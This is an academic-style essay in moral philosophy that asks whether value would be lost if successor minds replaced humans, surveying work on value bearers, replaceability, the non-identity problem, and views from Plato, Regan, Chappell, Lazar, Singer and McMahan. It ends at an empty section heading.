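# Whether value can persist when its bearers are replaced by successor minds

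## Bearers of value, successors and what replacement means

Whether value can outlast the people who now hold it is a question in ethics and value theory, the study of what is good and why. Suppose that minds of another kind, artificial or biological, replaced all humans, and that these successors loved one another, made beautiful things and felt joy. Would the world have lost anything of value?

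Some people see nothing objectionable in successor minds replacing human beings, provided the successors have the same goods. They think love, beauty, joy and consciousness are what matter, and that human beings matter because they currently hold these goods. People who object do so for different reasons. Some think that each person who died was irreplaceable, or that particular friendships and languages matter, not just the existence of friendship and language. Others have no complaint about the resulting world but object to what someone would have to do to bring it about.

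The question rests on a large assumption, that the successors really do love and enjoy things. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Alexandre Erler (2024) imagines a world where unconscious systems keep advancing science and culture but nobody is there to experience the results. He doubts that such a world would hold much value. Assuming that the successors are conscious separates the puzzle about replacement from the puzzle about machine consciousness.

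The idea that artificial successors might be welcome goes back at least to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book *Mind Children* appeared in 1988, and to Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) expected human culture to become independent of biology and pass to descendants who would design still cleverer descendants. Minsky's (1994) *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* answers yes, "but they will be our children". Minsky saw little sense in dividing the future into "us" and "them", since he expected people to replace their own bodies and brains until they became machines. Both men compare succession to parenthood. Parents expect their children to outlive them, and few regard that as a catastrophe, so if the machines are our children, their succession can seem normal.

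### Value and its bearers

A thing has *instrumental value* when it is good only as a means to something else, and *final value* when it is good for its own sake. A bus ticket has instrumental value. The evening with old friends at the end of the ride has final value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) arrives at the distinction by repeated questioning. Why is it good to help people in need? Because it is good that their needs be met. Why is that good? Perhaps because it brings them pleasure. And what is good about pleasure? Sooner or later the only answer left is "it just is", and at that point the chain has reached something with final value. (The entry keeps the traditional phrase "intrinsic value" for this. Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the tradition of Kant, prefers "final", because she thinks that a thing can be good for its own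 sake partly through its relations to other things. Her example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan and the role that it plays in our lives.)

William Frankena, a twentieth-century moral philosopher, drew up one of the longest lists of final goods. It includes consciousness, pleasure, beauty, love, knowledge, virtue, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. The list covers all the goods that people hope to find again in successors, but it does not specify what these words refer to.

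The *bearer* of a value is the thing that has the value, such as a person, an experience, a painting or a marriage. After a birthday party, one can say that the party was good, that the fun was good, or that it was good that Anna had fun, and each remark names a different bearer. Philosophers have defended most of these options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Panayot Butchvarov assigned final value, or value for its own sake, to properties, such as being conscious, and Roderick Chisholm to states of affairs, such as someone's being conscious. Miles Tucker assigns it to concrete things with a place in space and time, including lives. In *A Distinction in Value* (1999), Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that ordinary objects can have final value too. A dress that belonged to Princess Diana may be valuable for its own sake because it was hers, and an exact duplicate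 would lack that history. W. D. Ross, who took facts to be the only bearers, would have assigned the value to some fact about the dress instead.

Whether value survives replacement depends on whether a description of the valuable thing has to mention a particular individual. If what is good is that *someone* is happy, a successor's happiness will serve as well as Anna's, but if what is good is Anna's life, nothing a successor does can supply it. Choosing a category of bearer does not settle the matter by itself, because "Anna is happy" and "someone is happy" both describe states of affairs.

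Philosophers mark the same contrast with the words *type* and *token*. A type is a kind, and a token is one instance of it. Joy is a type, and the joy you felt this morning is a token. When a sheet of white paper burns, its own whiteness is destroyed, but whiteness in general is unaffected. Types are hard to eliminate because a single new token is enough for a type to continue. A person, however, is a token, and a token does not return once it is gone.

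### Reasons that concern someone, and reasons that do not

An *individual-affecting reason* rests on an act being better or worse for an individual who exists, or will exist, whatever we do. A dentist has such a reason to treat your toothache, because the treatment makes you better off. An *impersonal reason* is a reason to bring about more good, whoever enjoys it. Suppose a couple expect that any child of theirs would be happy. If that happiness gives them a reason to have a child, the reason is impersonal, because the child will exist only if they choose to have one.

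*Utilitarianism and Interests* argues that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, because never existing would then have been worse for that person, and there would have been no such person for it to be worse for. But the essay allows that existing can be *good* for someone without being better than the alternative. There can therefore be a "wide" individual-affecting reason to create happy individuals, as well as the "narrow" sort just defined. Philosophers who accept only the narrow sort side with Jan Narveson, who favoured making existing people happy but was neutral about creating happy people.

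The *non-identity problem*, which Derek Parfit set out at length in the 1980s, shows that the two sorts of reason can support very different conclusions. Which people come into existence depends on exactly when and by whom they are conceived, so almost any large policy changes who will live later. Suppose a community uses up its natural resources, and the people alive two centuries later are much worse off than the people who would have existed if it had conserved them. These worse-off people would never have been born under conservation, and their lives are still worth living, so the choice was not worse for any of them. If an act can be wrong only when it is bad for someone, the community did nothing wrong. Most people find that very hard to believe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes how many philosophers turned to impersonal reasons in response.

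Successor minds raise the same problem. A human child who might have been born and the artificial mind someone makes instead are clearly different individuals, so the choice between them cannot be better or worse for either.

### How successors might take over

The word "replacement" covers events with little in common morally. In *killing and replacing*, someone kills existing people and successors take their place. In *generational replacement*, everyone now alive lives out their life, and successors come into being instead of human children. Moravec describes something close to this in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a summary of his later book *Robot*. He suggests that humans can probably arrange a comfortable retirement, with "tame" superintelligences to look after them for a while, before they fade away.

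In *gradual transformation*, the individuals who exist now become successors themselves. Minsky's part-by-part replacement of the body and brain is one version. Moravec describes a more detailed one, an imaginary operation in which a robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that models it. The patient presses a button to switch that layer over to the program, and should notice no difference. The surgeon then removes the tissue and moves to the next layer, until the skull is empty and the patient's mind runs on a computer. Philosophers dispute whether the patient survives such uploading. If the patient does survive, Erler would count human extinction by this route as "benign", since the individuals who made up humanity would still exist.

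### One hundred people

To illustrate these differences, suppose 100 people each have 40 more years to live, and each year contains 5 units of well-being, which measures how well a life goes for the one living it. If nobody intervenes, 100 new humans will follow them and each live for 40 years at the same level. Each group's well-being totals 100 × 40 × 5 = 20,000 units.

In Case 1, someone painlessly kills the 100 people now. Successor minds replace them immediately, 100 of them at any time, and have 6 units a year for the whole 80 years. In Case 2, the 100 people live out their 40 years at 5 units a year. Then 100 successors follow them instead of human children, and have 6 units a year.

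| | First 40 years | Next 40 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 20,000 (people) | 20,000 (new humans) | 40,000 |
| Case 1: killing and replacing | 24,000 (successors) | 24,000 (successors) | 48,000 |
| Case 2: generational replacement | 20,000 (people) | 24,000 (successors) | 44,000 |

Case 1 has the highest total, but each of the 100 people loses all 200 units they had ahead of them. In Case 2, each has exactly what they would have had anyway. The example stipulates this by holding them at 5, although real people might mind a great deal that no human children were coming.

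Half of Case 1's advantage over no replacement comes from the later 40 years, and Case 2 has that half as well. The killing adds only the other 4,000 units, by taking 20,000 from the people who would have lived them and giving 24,000 to others.

Someone who accepts only impersonal reasons, and measures the good by the total, will rank Case 1 first, Case 2 second and no replacement last. If they accept only narrow individual-affecting reasons, they will rank Case 1 last and the other two equally, since neither of those is worse for anyone who exists whatever we do. Someone can also accept both kinds of reason, and the ranking then depends on their relative weight. Suppose that each unit an existing person loses counts against an act by an extra fifth of a unit, beyond its effect on the total. This lowers the value assigned to Case 1 by 4,000, so that it ties with Case 2. If the extra weight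 is two fifths of a unit, Case 1 ties with no replacement.

A gradual transformation in which everybody gains can produce the same total as one in which someone kills everybody. If the 100 people themselves turned into successors, and each lived 80 years at 6 instead of 40 years at 5, the sum would again be 48,000.

The example also favours adding up value, because it puts human and successor well-being on one scale and treats the value of a history as the sum of the well-being in it. G. E. Moore denied that the value of a whole must equal the sum of the values of its parts. Ross argued in support that it is better for a good person to be happy and a bad person unhappy than the reverse, even where the amounts of happiness and virtue are the same. If he is right, a history with 48,000 units of well-being might be worse than one with 40,000.

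In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit sorts comparisons by whether the same people exist in both outcomes and, if not, whether the same number do. He finds the hardest questions where the numbers differ, a complication the example mostly avoids. Case 2 and the outcome without replacement each contain 200 individuals, 100 of whom exist in both. Case 1 also contains 200 if each successor lives the full 80 years, and more if the successors have generations of their own.

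### Three claims that people run together

When people say that successors could take our place without loss, they may have any of three claims in mind:

- (a) The same kinds of good would exist afterwards, in equal or greater amount.
- (b) The particular things that people value now would survive.
- (c) Bringing the replacement about would be justified.

Claim (a) is about types, claim (b) is about tokens, and claim (c) is about what someone may do. It is easy to move from one to another without noticing. In his preview, Moravec calls the machines "ourselves in more potent form", which suggests that something of us survives. He then calls them humanity's best hope for a long-term future and says that we ought to help them and bow out when we can no longer contribute. That last claim is about what we should do, and it needs more support than the machines' resemblance to us.

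In Case 1, (a) is true by stipulation, because the successors have love, beauty and joy, and more total well-being than humans would have had. But the 100 people are dead and their friendships have ended, so (b) fails for much of what they cared about. It could still hold for some things, since the successors might keep the paintings and go on speaking the language. Where (b) does fail, replacement need not be the cause, because the same 100 people would also be dead after 40 years without it. Ordinary human succession preserves no individual forever, so if generational replacement loses some particular thing that ordinary succession keeps, that thing must span generations, as a family line, a tradition or the human species does.

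Getting from (a) to (c) requires a moral theory. Total utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest sum of well-being, would suffice. Case 1 has the largest sum of the three options, so on this view an agent who could choose only among these three ought to kill the 100 people. Anyone who thinks that people have a right not to be killed, or that individual-affecting reasons carry enough extra weight, can accept every number in the table and still reject the conclusion. Common sense distinguishes ending a life from failing to start one. *Saving Lives vs Creating Lives* points out that contraception isn't murder, and explains this by our especially strong reasons not to harm or wrong particular individuals. The essay still holds that we have some weaker reason to bring happy people into existence. McMahan (2012), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, also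 defends such a reason, but concedes that it is hard to weigh the benefit of being created against benefits to people who already exist. That problem is acute in Case 1, because the successors' gains would have to outweigh the 100 deaths.

Case 2 removes the killing, and with it the most obvious objection to (c), but it does not establish (c). A person might still think that humans have good reason to want human children to follow them, or that nobody has the authority to decide that for everyone.

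One can also defend creating successors without claiming that they would match or exceed the good of a human future. Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, to whom Erler is replying, propose artificial successors as an insurance policy, for use if runaway climate change or a pandemic is about to wipe out humanity. They regard human extinction as a tragedy, and they argue for successors by comparison with a world in which nobody comes after us. A successor population could be better than that while falling well short of 40,000.

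## The picture of persons as vessels of value

Lavazza and Vilaça only need to show that successors would be better than nothing. Anyone who says that successors could take our place without loss needs a stronger premise. One candidate is the *vessel view*, according to which individuals matter only because they hold or produce something else valuable. Older writing often uses "receptacle" instead of "vessel". If joy is what matters and people are simply where it happens, joy that happens elsewhere is just as good.

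Philosophers who use this image mostly do so to criticize what Plato wrote about love and what utilitarians say about happiness.

### Loving beauty and loving a person

In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates repeats what he says a woman named Diotima taught him about love. Lloyd Gerson, in *A Platonic Reading of Plato's Symposium*, lists the steps of the ascent she describes. The lover starts with individual beautiful bodies and goes on to all beautiful bodies, then to beautiful practices and laws, then to areas of knowledge, and finally to beauty "by itself". The person whose looks first attracted the lover is on the lowest step.

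Gregory Vlastos, a historian of ancient philosophy, called this the "cardinal flaw" in Plato's theory. He objects that Plato would have us love people only so far as they are good and beautiful. Since everyone is also partly ugly, mean or ridiculous, we would end up loving an abstract version of a person, put together from their best qualities, and never the individual. Martha Nussbaum quotes the central passage in *The speech of Alcibiades* (1986). In her summary of the charge, Plato treats the person as "a seat of valuable properties", which is close to the idea of a vessel.

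Vlastos found the same pattern in the *Lysis*, Plato's dialogue about friendship. A set of University of Vermont course notes, *Gregory Vlastos 'The Individual as an Object of Love in Plato'*, describes a chain of reasons in the dialogue, in which we love the doctor for the sake of health, and health for the sake of something further, until we reach something we love for itself. On Vlastos's account, a friend, like the doctor, comes somewhere in the middle of this chain.

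If that is right, a lover who met someone with the same fine qualities, or finer ones, would have no reason based on love to stay with the first person. And if successors were more beautiful than we are, a lover of beauty could love them instead of us.

Plato may not have believed this himself. Nussbaum points out that, after Diotima's speech, Plato brings in Alcibiades, a politician and general in love with Socrates. Alcibiades says that other people may share Socrates's virtues, but that nobody past or present is like him. If the theory leaves out love for a unique individual, Plato seems to have been aware of the omission. In *The Platonic Sage in Love*, John Dillon (2003) also argues that Plato cannot have intended the lover to leave the beloved behind.

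Nussbaum finds it hard to say what makes a person unique in the sense Vlastos cares about. Perhaps it is a new combination of qualities, each of them repeatable, or something "more elusive and shadowy". If it is the combination, a successor could in principle have it too, and someone who loves you for it might then have no objection to your double.

### Cups and receptacles

In *The Case for Animal Rights*, Tom Regan (1985) uses the image to criticize utilitarianism. A cup may contain sweet liquids, bitter ones or a mixture, but only the liquids have value. He says that utilitarians regard you and me as like the cup, because they value our feelings of satisfaction and frustration rather than us.

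Regan thinks that this has ugly results once utilitarians start adding feelings up. He imagines an Aunt Bea, who is old, cranky and rich, and who wants to go on living. Her heir could have her killed without anyone finding out, give a handsome sum to a children's hospital, and enjoy the rest on a beach in Acapulco. If that produces the best balance of satisfaction over frustration, utilitarianism makes killing her a duty. Regan proposes instead that individuals have "inherent value", which does not depend on their usefulness to others and which everyone who has it has equally. His Respect Principle, as Mary Anne Warren (1987), in *A Critique of Regan's Animal Rights Theory*, summarises it, forbids us to treat beings with inherent value as mere receptacles. (Warren herself finds his case for strong animal rights unpersuasive.)

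Nobody takes Aunt Bea's place in this story. Peter Singer's version of the image, from his book *Practical Ethics*, comes closer to the subject of succession. Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Value Receptacles* (2015), quotes it and finds it evocative but imprecise. Singer is describing what he calls the total version of utilitarianism. It is as if sentient beings were receptacles of something valuable, he writes, and breaking one did not matter so long as the contents could go into another "without any getting spilt". (Singer's own thesis about which beings are replaceable is a further matter.)

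The image of pouring value from one person into another is misleading, though. When one person dies and another comes into being, the first person's joys end and new ones begin, but none pass between them. Joy continues as a type, while the particular joys the dead person would have had never occur.

The separation between cup and contents is also open to question. In *Respect of Utilitarianism*, Scott Wilson (2006) replies that Regan misunderstands both intrinsic value and hedonism, the view that pleasure alone is good in itself. Wilson argues that pleasures are states of individuals, so a person who values a pleasure thereby values the individual who has it. One might compare pleasure to a cup's warmth instead of its contents, since the warmth cannot exist without the cup.

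This correction to the image is fair, but it gives the individual little protection, because someone who cares about cups only when they are warm will happily swap one that has gone cold for a hot one.

### Good because it is good for someone

Chappell defends utilitarianism. He thinks the receptacle accusation applies to some crude forms of the theory but not to the best one, and he separates several complaints that the image combines.

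Some critics complain that utilitarians care about experiences and not about the people who have them. Suppose a utilitarian comes across Bob in agony. She wants the world to have the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain, so she relieves his pain. The fact that this is good for Bob plays no part in her reasoning. Chappell calls her view *utility fundamentalism*, the view that pleasure is good and people are where it happens. He agrees with the critics that this view is perverse.

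The alternative is *welfarism*, which he credits to Wilson. According to welfarism, pleasure is good because it is good for the individual who feels it, and suffering is bad because it is bad for the individual who suffers. A welfarist relieves Bob's agony for Bob's sake.

Both utilitarians would help Bob, so Chappell needs an odd case to tell them apart. Suppose both become convinced that some pain is good for Bob in itself. (He claims only that a well-meaning person might believe this, not that it is possible.) The welfarist would no longer see any reason to remove the pain for its own sake. The fundamentalist would still want to remove it, because she never wanted to do so for Bob's benefit.

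Welfarism holds that happiness matters because it is good for someone, but it does not specify whom. Anna's happiness is good because it is good for Anna, and a successor's would be good because it is good for the successor. A welfarist could still regard Anna and the successor as interchangeable.

### One value or many

Chappell illustrates that worry with Connie the Consequentialist, who has two poison victims in front of her and enough anti-venom to save one. Total utility will be the same whichever she saves. Connie looks at their pleading faces, realises this, and feels completely indifferent, as if choosing between a $20 bill and two tens.

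Connie's mistake is to regard the two people as *fungible*, meaning that each could be exchanged for an equal substitute with nothing to regret. There may be nothing wrong with what she does next, which might be to toss a coin, as perhaps anyone should.

Chappell calls fungibility "the mark of the instrumental". If all you want is to quench your thirst, you will not care if someone switches your glass of water for an identical one, because either would quench it. If you wanted *that* glass, the switch would frustrate your desire. So if two people seem interchangeable to Connie, this suggests that she does not want either to live for that person's own sake, but sees each as a means to something else she wants.

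The utilitarian wants a high total of well-being, but the usual idea of a means doesn't quite fit the relation between one person's well-being and that total. A bus ticket is a means to an evening with friends because it helps bring the evening about, whereas one person's well-being is part of the total. Chappell therefore distinguishes causal means from *constitutive* means, which serve an end by being part of it. His example is a foot massage. He is indifferent between a massage for his left foot and an equally pleasant one for his right, because he wants pleasure of that sort and massaging either foot would provide it. Treating feet as constitutive means seems harmless, but utilitarians are accused of treating people in the same way.

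*Token-monistic utilitarianism* is the view that only one thing has final value, namely aggregate welfare. *Token-pluralistic utilitarianism*, the form Chappell defends, is the view that each person's welfare has final value separately, so my happiness and yours are distinct goods. A token-pluralist can still believe that welfare is the only *type* of final good, but she denies that there is only one token of it.

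If Connie were a token-pluralist, she would feel ambivalent rather than indifferent. She would have a separate, equally strong reason to save each of the two people, and she would regret the loss of the one she didn't save. Chappell compares choosing whether to save a great painting or an equally great sculpture with choosing between two equally good ways to save one painting. Only the first choice involves giving something up.

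He makes the same point about costs. If you invest $5 and get $10 back, you have no reason to regret spending the $5, because both sums are parts of one thing you want, your wealth. If you harm one person to benefit another more, the benefit may *outweigh* the harm but does not *cancel* it, and the harm remains regrettable for the sake of the person who suffers it. In a blog post, *wronging for utilitarians* (2015), Chappell adds that token-pluralism explains how an agent can do more than lower total value, and can wrong a particular person by giving too little weight to that person's interests.

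All of this is compatible with people's lives being measurable. Chappell points out that two values might balance so exactly that adding a dollar to either side would settle what you do, and you might still be torn between them. So the units of well-being in the example of the 100 people do not by themselves make those people interchangeable.

### Lazar's objections

Seth Lazar, in *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options* (2019), suspects that token-monism is a straw man. He argues that aggregate well-being is just the well-being of individuals taken together, so if the aggregate has value for its own sake, each individual's well-being does too. Valuing the whole for its own sake and the parts only as means would be a conceptual mistake, and he thinks it is uncharitable to suppose that this mistake is what worried critics of utilitarianism.

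Chappell (2018), in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, replies that a person's basic desire can be for a whole, with their concern for its parts derived entirely from that desire. Such a person will not care if parts are swapped, so long as the value of the whole stays the same. He seems to be right. A theatre owner, for example, may want a full house without wanting any particular person to come, even though the full house just is the people in the seats.

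Lazar also objects that attitudes are beside the point. Critics of utilitarianism often appeal to the *separateness of persons*, following John Rawls's complaint that utilitarians do not take the distinction between persons seriously. Lazar takes this complaint to be about what we ought to do, and a token-pluralist may do exactly what a token-monist does. He imagines a nature reserve manager who has to cull some kangaroos to spare the rest starvation and disease. It would be callous to feel no ambivalence about the deaths. But Lazar thinks the cull is defensible, because kangaroos lack the moral status of human beings and we may treat them as "mere sites for the realisation of value". If so, we can treat something as a vessel and still regret its loss.

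He also finds hardships within a single life that later benefits justify but do not cancel, such as getting up at all hours to housetrain his Labrador. So fungibility cannot distinguish trade-offs between people from those within one life.

In *Acts, Attitudes, and the Separateness of Persons* (2018), Chappell answers that if each kangaroo's death calls for regret, we are already treating the kangaroo as more than a mere site. He thinks cases vary within a single life. If you have one painkiller and expect equal headaches today and tomorrow, it seems right to be indifferent about when to take it. But someone who chooses to become a human rights lawyer rather than a struggling artist may reasonably go on regretting the creative life they gave up. Chappell also challenges critics who think the separateness of persons forbids certain sacrifices to start from what it is to value a person properly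 and show how the prohibition follows, rather than just building it into the definition.

Lazar considers two people, Gareth and Geraint. A token-pluralist values the well-being of each for its own sake. She recognises that Geraint suffers a real loss if she sacrifices his interests for a marginally better outcome for Gareth, but she will still sacrifice them. Each man affects what she ought to do only through what his well-being adds to the total. Lazar concludes that both are still value receptacles, "even if their well-being is not fungible". To be more than that, they would have to matter *unconditionally*. Geraint would then have some extra protection that any benefit to Gareth must also outweigh, so a benefit of X + 1 to Gareth would not be enough to justify a harm of X to Geraint.

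Lazar admits that this argument assumes his own account of moral status, which a utilitarian would reject. The argument also uses the word "receptacle" very broadly. If people are receptacles whenever their well-being alone determines what others should do for them, every simple maximising utilitarian treats people as receptacles, and the word adds little to the older complaint that utilitarians allow too many sacrifices.

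### Being a vessel and being replaceable

An individual is *replaceable* if creating another can morally offset the loss of the first. Someone can accept that people are replaceable while denying that they are mere vessels.

Suppose Anna dies painlessly and an equally happy person, Ben, comes into existence. A welfarist who believes that only total welfare has final value agrees that Anna's happiness was good because it was good for Anna, so the welfarist does not see Anna as just the place where happiness occurred. But the welfarist also thinks that Ben's happiness fully makes up for Anna's death. A token-pluralist could agree that Ben's life offsets the loss but insist that there is still something to regret, because Anna herself is gone.

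| View | Is happiness good because it is good for someone? | Is there anything to regret if an equally happy newcomer takes a person's place? | Can a greater benefit to others justify the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility fundamentalism, with one final value | No | No | Yes |
| Welfarism, with one final value | Yes | No | Yes |
| Token-pluralistic utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lazar's view | Yes | Yes | Only if it also outweighs the person's extra protection |

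The three utilitarian views disagree about why happiness matters and about what there is to regret. They need not disagree about what to do.

### Regret and the hundred people

In Case 1, someone kills 100 people and happier successors immediately replace them. A token-monist sees 48,000 units of well-being instead of 40,000 and finds nothing to regret. A token-pluralist sees 100 separate losses of 200 units each, and regrets each one for the sake of the person who suffers it. But if she ranks outcomes by total well-being, she will still put Case 1 first. Her regret may be sincere, and it might make her look harder for an option that spares people, but it doesn't help the 100 if she finds the exchange worthwhile.

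A utilitarian can make the exchange less attractive by changing what counts toward the total. Chappell observes that most of us would not think it good if someone died in the prime of life and a marginally happier substitute took their place. He suggests that death is bad partly because it thwarts a person's plans and projects, in addition to preventing good experiences. He puts no number on this harm, but in the example, Case 1 ranks below generational replacement if thwarting each person's plans is worse than a loss of 40 units, and below no replacement at all if it is worse than a loss of 80. Both thresholds double if the successors enjoy 7 units a year instead of 6. As long as the harm is finite, successors who are happy enough will outweigh it.

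Lazar's extra protection would also count against Case 1, where each person loses 200 units so that a successor can have 240 over the same years. But he does not claim the protection is absolute, and a much larger gain might overcome it.

It is harder to say what there is to regret in Case 2, the generational replacement, because the missing human children are merely possible people. Chappell thinks a utilitarian can value existing people she has never heard of through a general concern that stands in for the particular concern she would have if she knew about them. That will not work for a child who never exists, because there is no such child to know about.

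Chappell suggests that we can still have distinct desires about possible people. I may want Bill to have a happy child, and also want Max to have one. If only Bill does, I can regret the absence of Max's child, perhaps for the world's sake, though not for the child's. Chappell concedes that this is less convincing when nobody we know is involved. Indifference may seem the only sensible response to whether the 100th child born in the year 2500 will be a boy or a girl. He isn't sure that it is, but says that if distant future people really are fungible, every moral theory will have to accommodate that.

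On this account, someone could regret the human children who will never be born in Case 2. She could equally regret the successors who would never exist if people had human children instead.

The choice between existing people and successors is less symmetrical. Chappell considers a choice between helping Jane, who already exists, and bringing a happier person into existence in place of someone else. If you help Jane, there is no particular person you could have benefited but didn't. Similarly, if the 100 people refuse to make way, no successor suffers a loss, whereas in Case 1 each of the 100 does. Chappell accepts that this makes a moral difference, but he thinks the difference lies in what there is to regret and need not change which act is right. He leaves open whether we should prefer benefiting actual people to creating happier ones. In his view, respect for the separateness of persons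 does not require that preference, though the preference might be plausible on other grounds.

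## Whether one individual can replace another

Chappell leaves open whether benefits to people who already exist should count for more than the happiness of newcomers. Singer (2011) argues in *Taking Life*, an extract from the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, that a newcomer cannot make up for the death of a person, although he thinks a newcomer can make up for the death of some animals.

Singer starts with an old defence of meat eating. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that nobody gains more from the demand for bacon than the pig, since farmers would not breed pigs if nobody ate them. People who eat pork cut one pig's life short, but they also bring about the life of the next. Singer calls this the "replaceability argument". It does not justify factory farming, where the animals' lives seem to be more of a burden to them than a benefit, but he thinks it may hold for some animals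 whose lives are pleasant.

*Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* (McMahan, 2025) states the thesis that it can be permissible to kill an individual who is not self-conscious, provided that the killing is painless and the killer also causes another individual to exist whose life will contain at least as much good as the rest of the first one's life would have contained. The new individual must be one who would not otherwise have existed, so a farmer who kills a hen does not make up for the loss by hatching a chick they would have hatched anyway.

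The thesis does not depend on species, so it also covers human beings at a similar mental level, including fetuses and newborn infants. Singer illustrates this unwelcome implication with a story in which parents order a clone of each newborn child, altered so that its mind never develops beyond infancy. The clone lives happily until a surgeon painlessly kills it for its organs, and the sale of the organs pays for new clones. Singer doubts that anyone who defends meat eating on the grounds that animals are replaceable can easily condemn this practice.

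Self-consciousness matters here because a self-conscious being sees itself as existing over time and can want things for its future. Suppose someone painlessly kills a group of merely conscious animals in their sleep and creates an equal number in their place. Singer argues that, from the animals' perspective, this is no different from falling asleep and waking up, because they would have woken with no awareness of having existed before. But a person goes to sleep wanting to finish a degree, have children or simply go on living. Death thwarts those desires, and Singer holds that another being's birth is "insufficient compensation".

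It is hard to say which animals fall on which side of this line. Lori Gruen objects that a cow walking towards greener grass already wants something she must stay alive to get, even if she has no concept of death. Singer answers in the National Humanities Center's *Comments on: Taking Life* (2011) that the capacity to anticipate the future comes in degrees, and so does the wrongness of killing. The 100 people in Case 1 are clearly self-aware, so this doubt does not apply to them.

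### Hart's challenge and the moral ledger

The argument for protecting persons depends on *preference utilitarianism*, the view that we should satisfy preferences as far as possible, weighing them against one another where they conflict. Preference utilitarians already allow a person's preferences, even the desire to live, to be outweighed by those of other people. In his review of the first edition of *Practical Ethics*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why they can't also be outweighed by "new preferences created to take their place". If Anna's death allows Ben to exist, and Ben will want to live as much as she did and be as likely to get his wish, the total of satisfied preferences need not fall.

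Singer replies that satisfying a preference someone already has differs from creating a preference in order to satisfy it. We have a reason to give water to someone who is thirsty, but having plenty of water gives us no reason to make someone thirsty. We do sometimes cultivate a desire, as when we take a walk to work up an appetite before a good dinner, but we do this for a pleasure we already wanted.

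He therefore proposes the *debit view* of preferences. Creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying it cancels the debit. The balance can return to zero but never rises above it. Anna's death leaves a permanent debit, because her desire to live will never be satisfied. Ben's desires create new debits, and satisfying them can cancel only those debits, not Anna's.

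The debit view also explains why most people think it wrong to create a child who will be miserable, but do not think that anyone has a duty to create a happy one. A miserable child's unmet desires are debits that nobody can cancel. If all of a child's desires are satisfied, every debit is cancelled and the total is the same as if the child had never existed.

Nobody satisfies every desire. On this view, even the best life anyone can realistically hope for ends with a small debit, so it would have been better if none of us had been born. Singer regards this as a serious objection. He compares a universe without sentient life to one with several billion people who have love, friendship, absorbing work and music as good as Mozart's, but who are mortal and do not get everything they want. The second universe seems obviously better to him. To explain why, he adds a further kind of value that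 does not depend on anyone's preferences and may include pleasure, love, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty. He admits that this gives up one of the attractions of utilitarianism with a single value, since he now has to explain how to weigh the two kinds against each other, which isn't easy.

Singer makes a further concession in the National Humanities Center thread, where he agrees with Leslie Francis that a utilitarian must surely let large enough credits outweigh a debit, even if they do not cancel it. He claims only that an equally good new life does not balance the death of someone who wanted to live, so killing one being to make way for a *much* better life could still be justified. His claim is enough to answer Stephen for animals that can look ahead. It is less reassuring about successors, because their defenders usually expect them to be better off than we are.

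### Whether satisfying a desire does anyone any good

McMahan thinks the debit view is untenable. His argument begins with Bernard Williams's distinction between conditional and categorical desires. A desire is *conditional* if its satisfaction matters only on the assumption that you will be alive. McMahan's example, in the 1992 conference paper *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing*, is wanting to scratch an itch. You would be just as content if the itch went away. A *categorical* desire gives you a reason to go on living so that you can satisfy it. Someone who wants to see her daughter grow up would not be just as content if she stopped caring about it.

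The debit view is roughly right for conditional desires, which usually include thirst, Singer's main example. Even with thirst, though, McMahan reports from years of playing squash and tennis that a drink can be intensely pleasurable if you are dehydrated enough. But the debit view does not fit categorical desires, which are the ones that make a person's death so bad.

McMahan notes that we come into existence with no desires and develop categorical ones only as our minds mature. Suppose that well-being consists in satisfied preferences, but that each new desire is a privation and satisfying it merely removes the privation. Then nobody could ever be better off than neutral, anyone with a single frustrated desire would be below neutral, and no life would be worth living. McMahan concludes that a plausible preference theory must count forming a categorical desire and then satisfying it as positively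 good for the individual who does so. If this is good when Anna does it, it should also be good when Ben does it, even though Ben is new, and this is the claim Hart needs.

McMahan considers two possible solutions. The first is that new desires are worth having because they serve a standing desire, such as the desire to go on having a good life. But on the debit view, a good life could consist only in satisfying the desires we already have, so it is unclear why anyone would want new ones, which might be frustrated. The second is to accept only narrow individual-affecting reasons, so that Ben's satisfactions provide no reason to create him. But then there would also be no reason against creating a being whose every desire was bound to be frustrated, which Singer agrees is unacceptable.

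*Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (2009) recounts that Singer tentatively suggested a hybrid of this kind in the first edition of *Practical Ethics*. He proposed that utilitarians might count merely possible beings when dealing with animals that are not self-conscious, but only beings whose existence is already settled when dealing with self-conscious animals. He dropped the suggestion in the second edition.

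### The dilemma about priority

A defender might answer that Singer no longer relies on preferences alone. New lives can be worth creating because they contain joy and love, which are good whether or not anyone wants them. McMahan asks in reply how much such goods count against frustrated preferences.

Suppose no amount of joy could make up for one frustrated desire. Preferences would then have *lexical priority* over joy, by analogy with a dictionary, where every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow. Since everyone who is created will have some frustrated desires, it would be wrong to create anybody, a position known as *antinatalism*.

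Suppose instead that joy and love can outweigh frustrated preferences. Having children is permissible again, because the good in a child's life can outweigh the disappointments. But then the good in enough new lives can also outweigh Anna's frustrated desire to live, even if one new life might not be enough.

One could try to avoid antinatalism by giving lexical priority only to the preferences of people whose existence is already settled, since creating a child would not frustrate any of those preferences. A serious objection is that the mildest wish of anyone alive would then take precedence over the quality of every life that our choices bring about in later centuries. A community that used up its resources at its successors' expense would have acted exactly as it should.

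Singer has since become a hedonistic utilitarian, and McMahan once wondered whether this made persons replaceable in Singer's view. McMahan now thinks the change makes no difference. Whether a utilitarian must regard people as replaceable depends on whether their theory includes impersonal reasons to create good lives, and a utilitarian can accept or reject such reasons whether or not they are a hedonist.

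### Same-number and different-number choices

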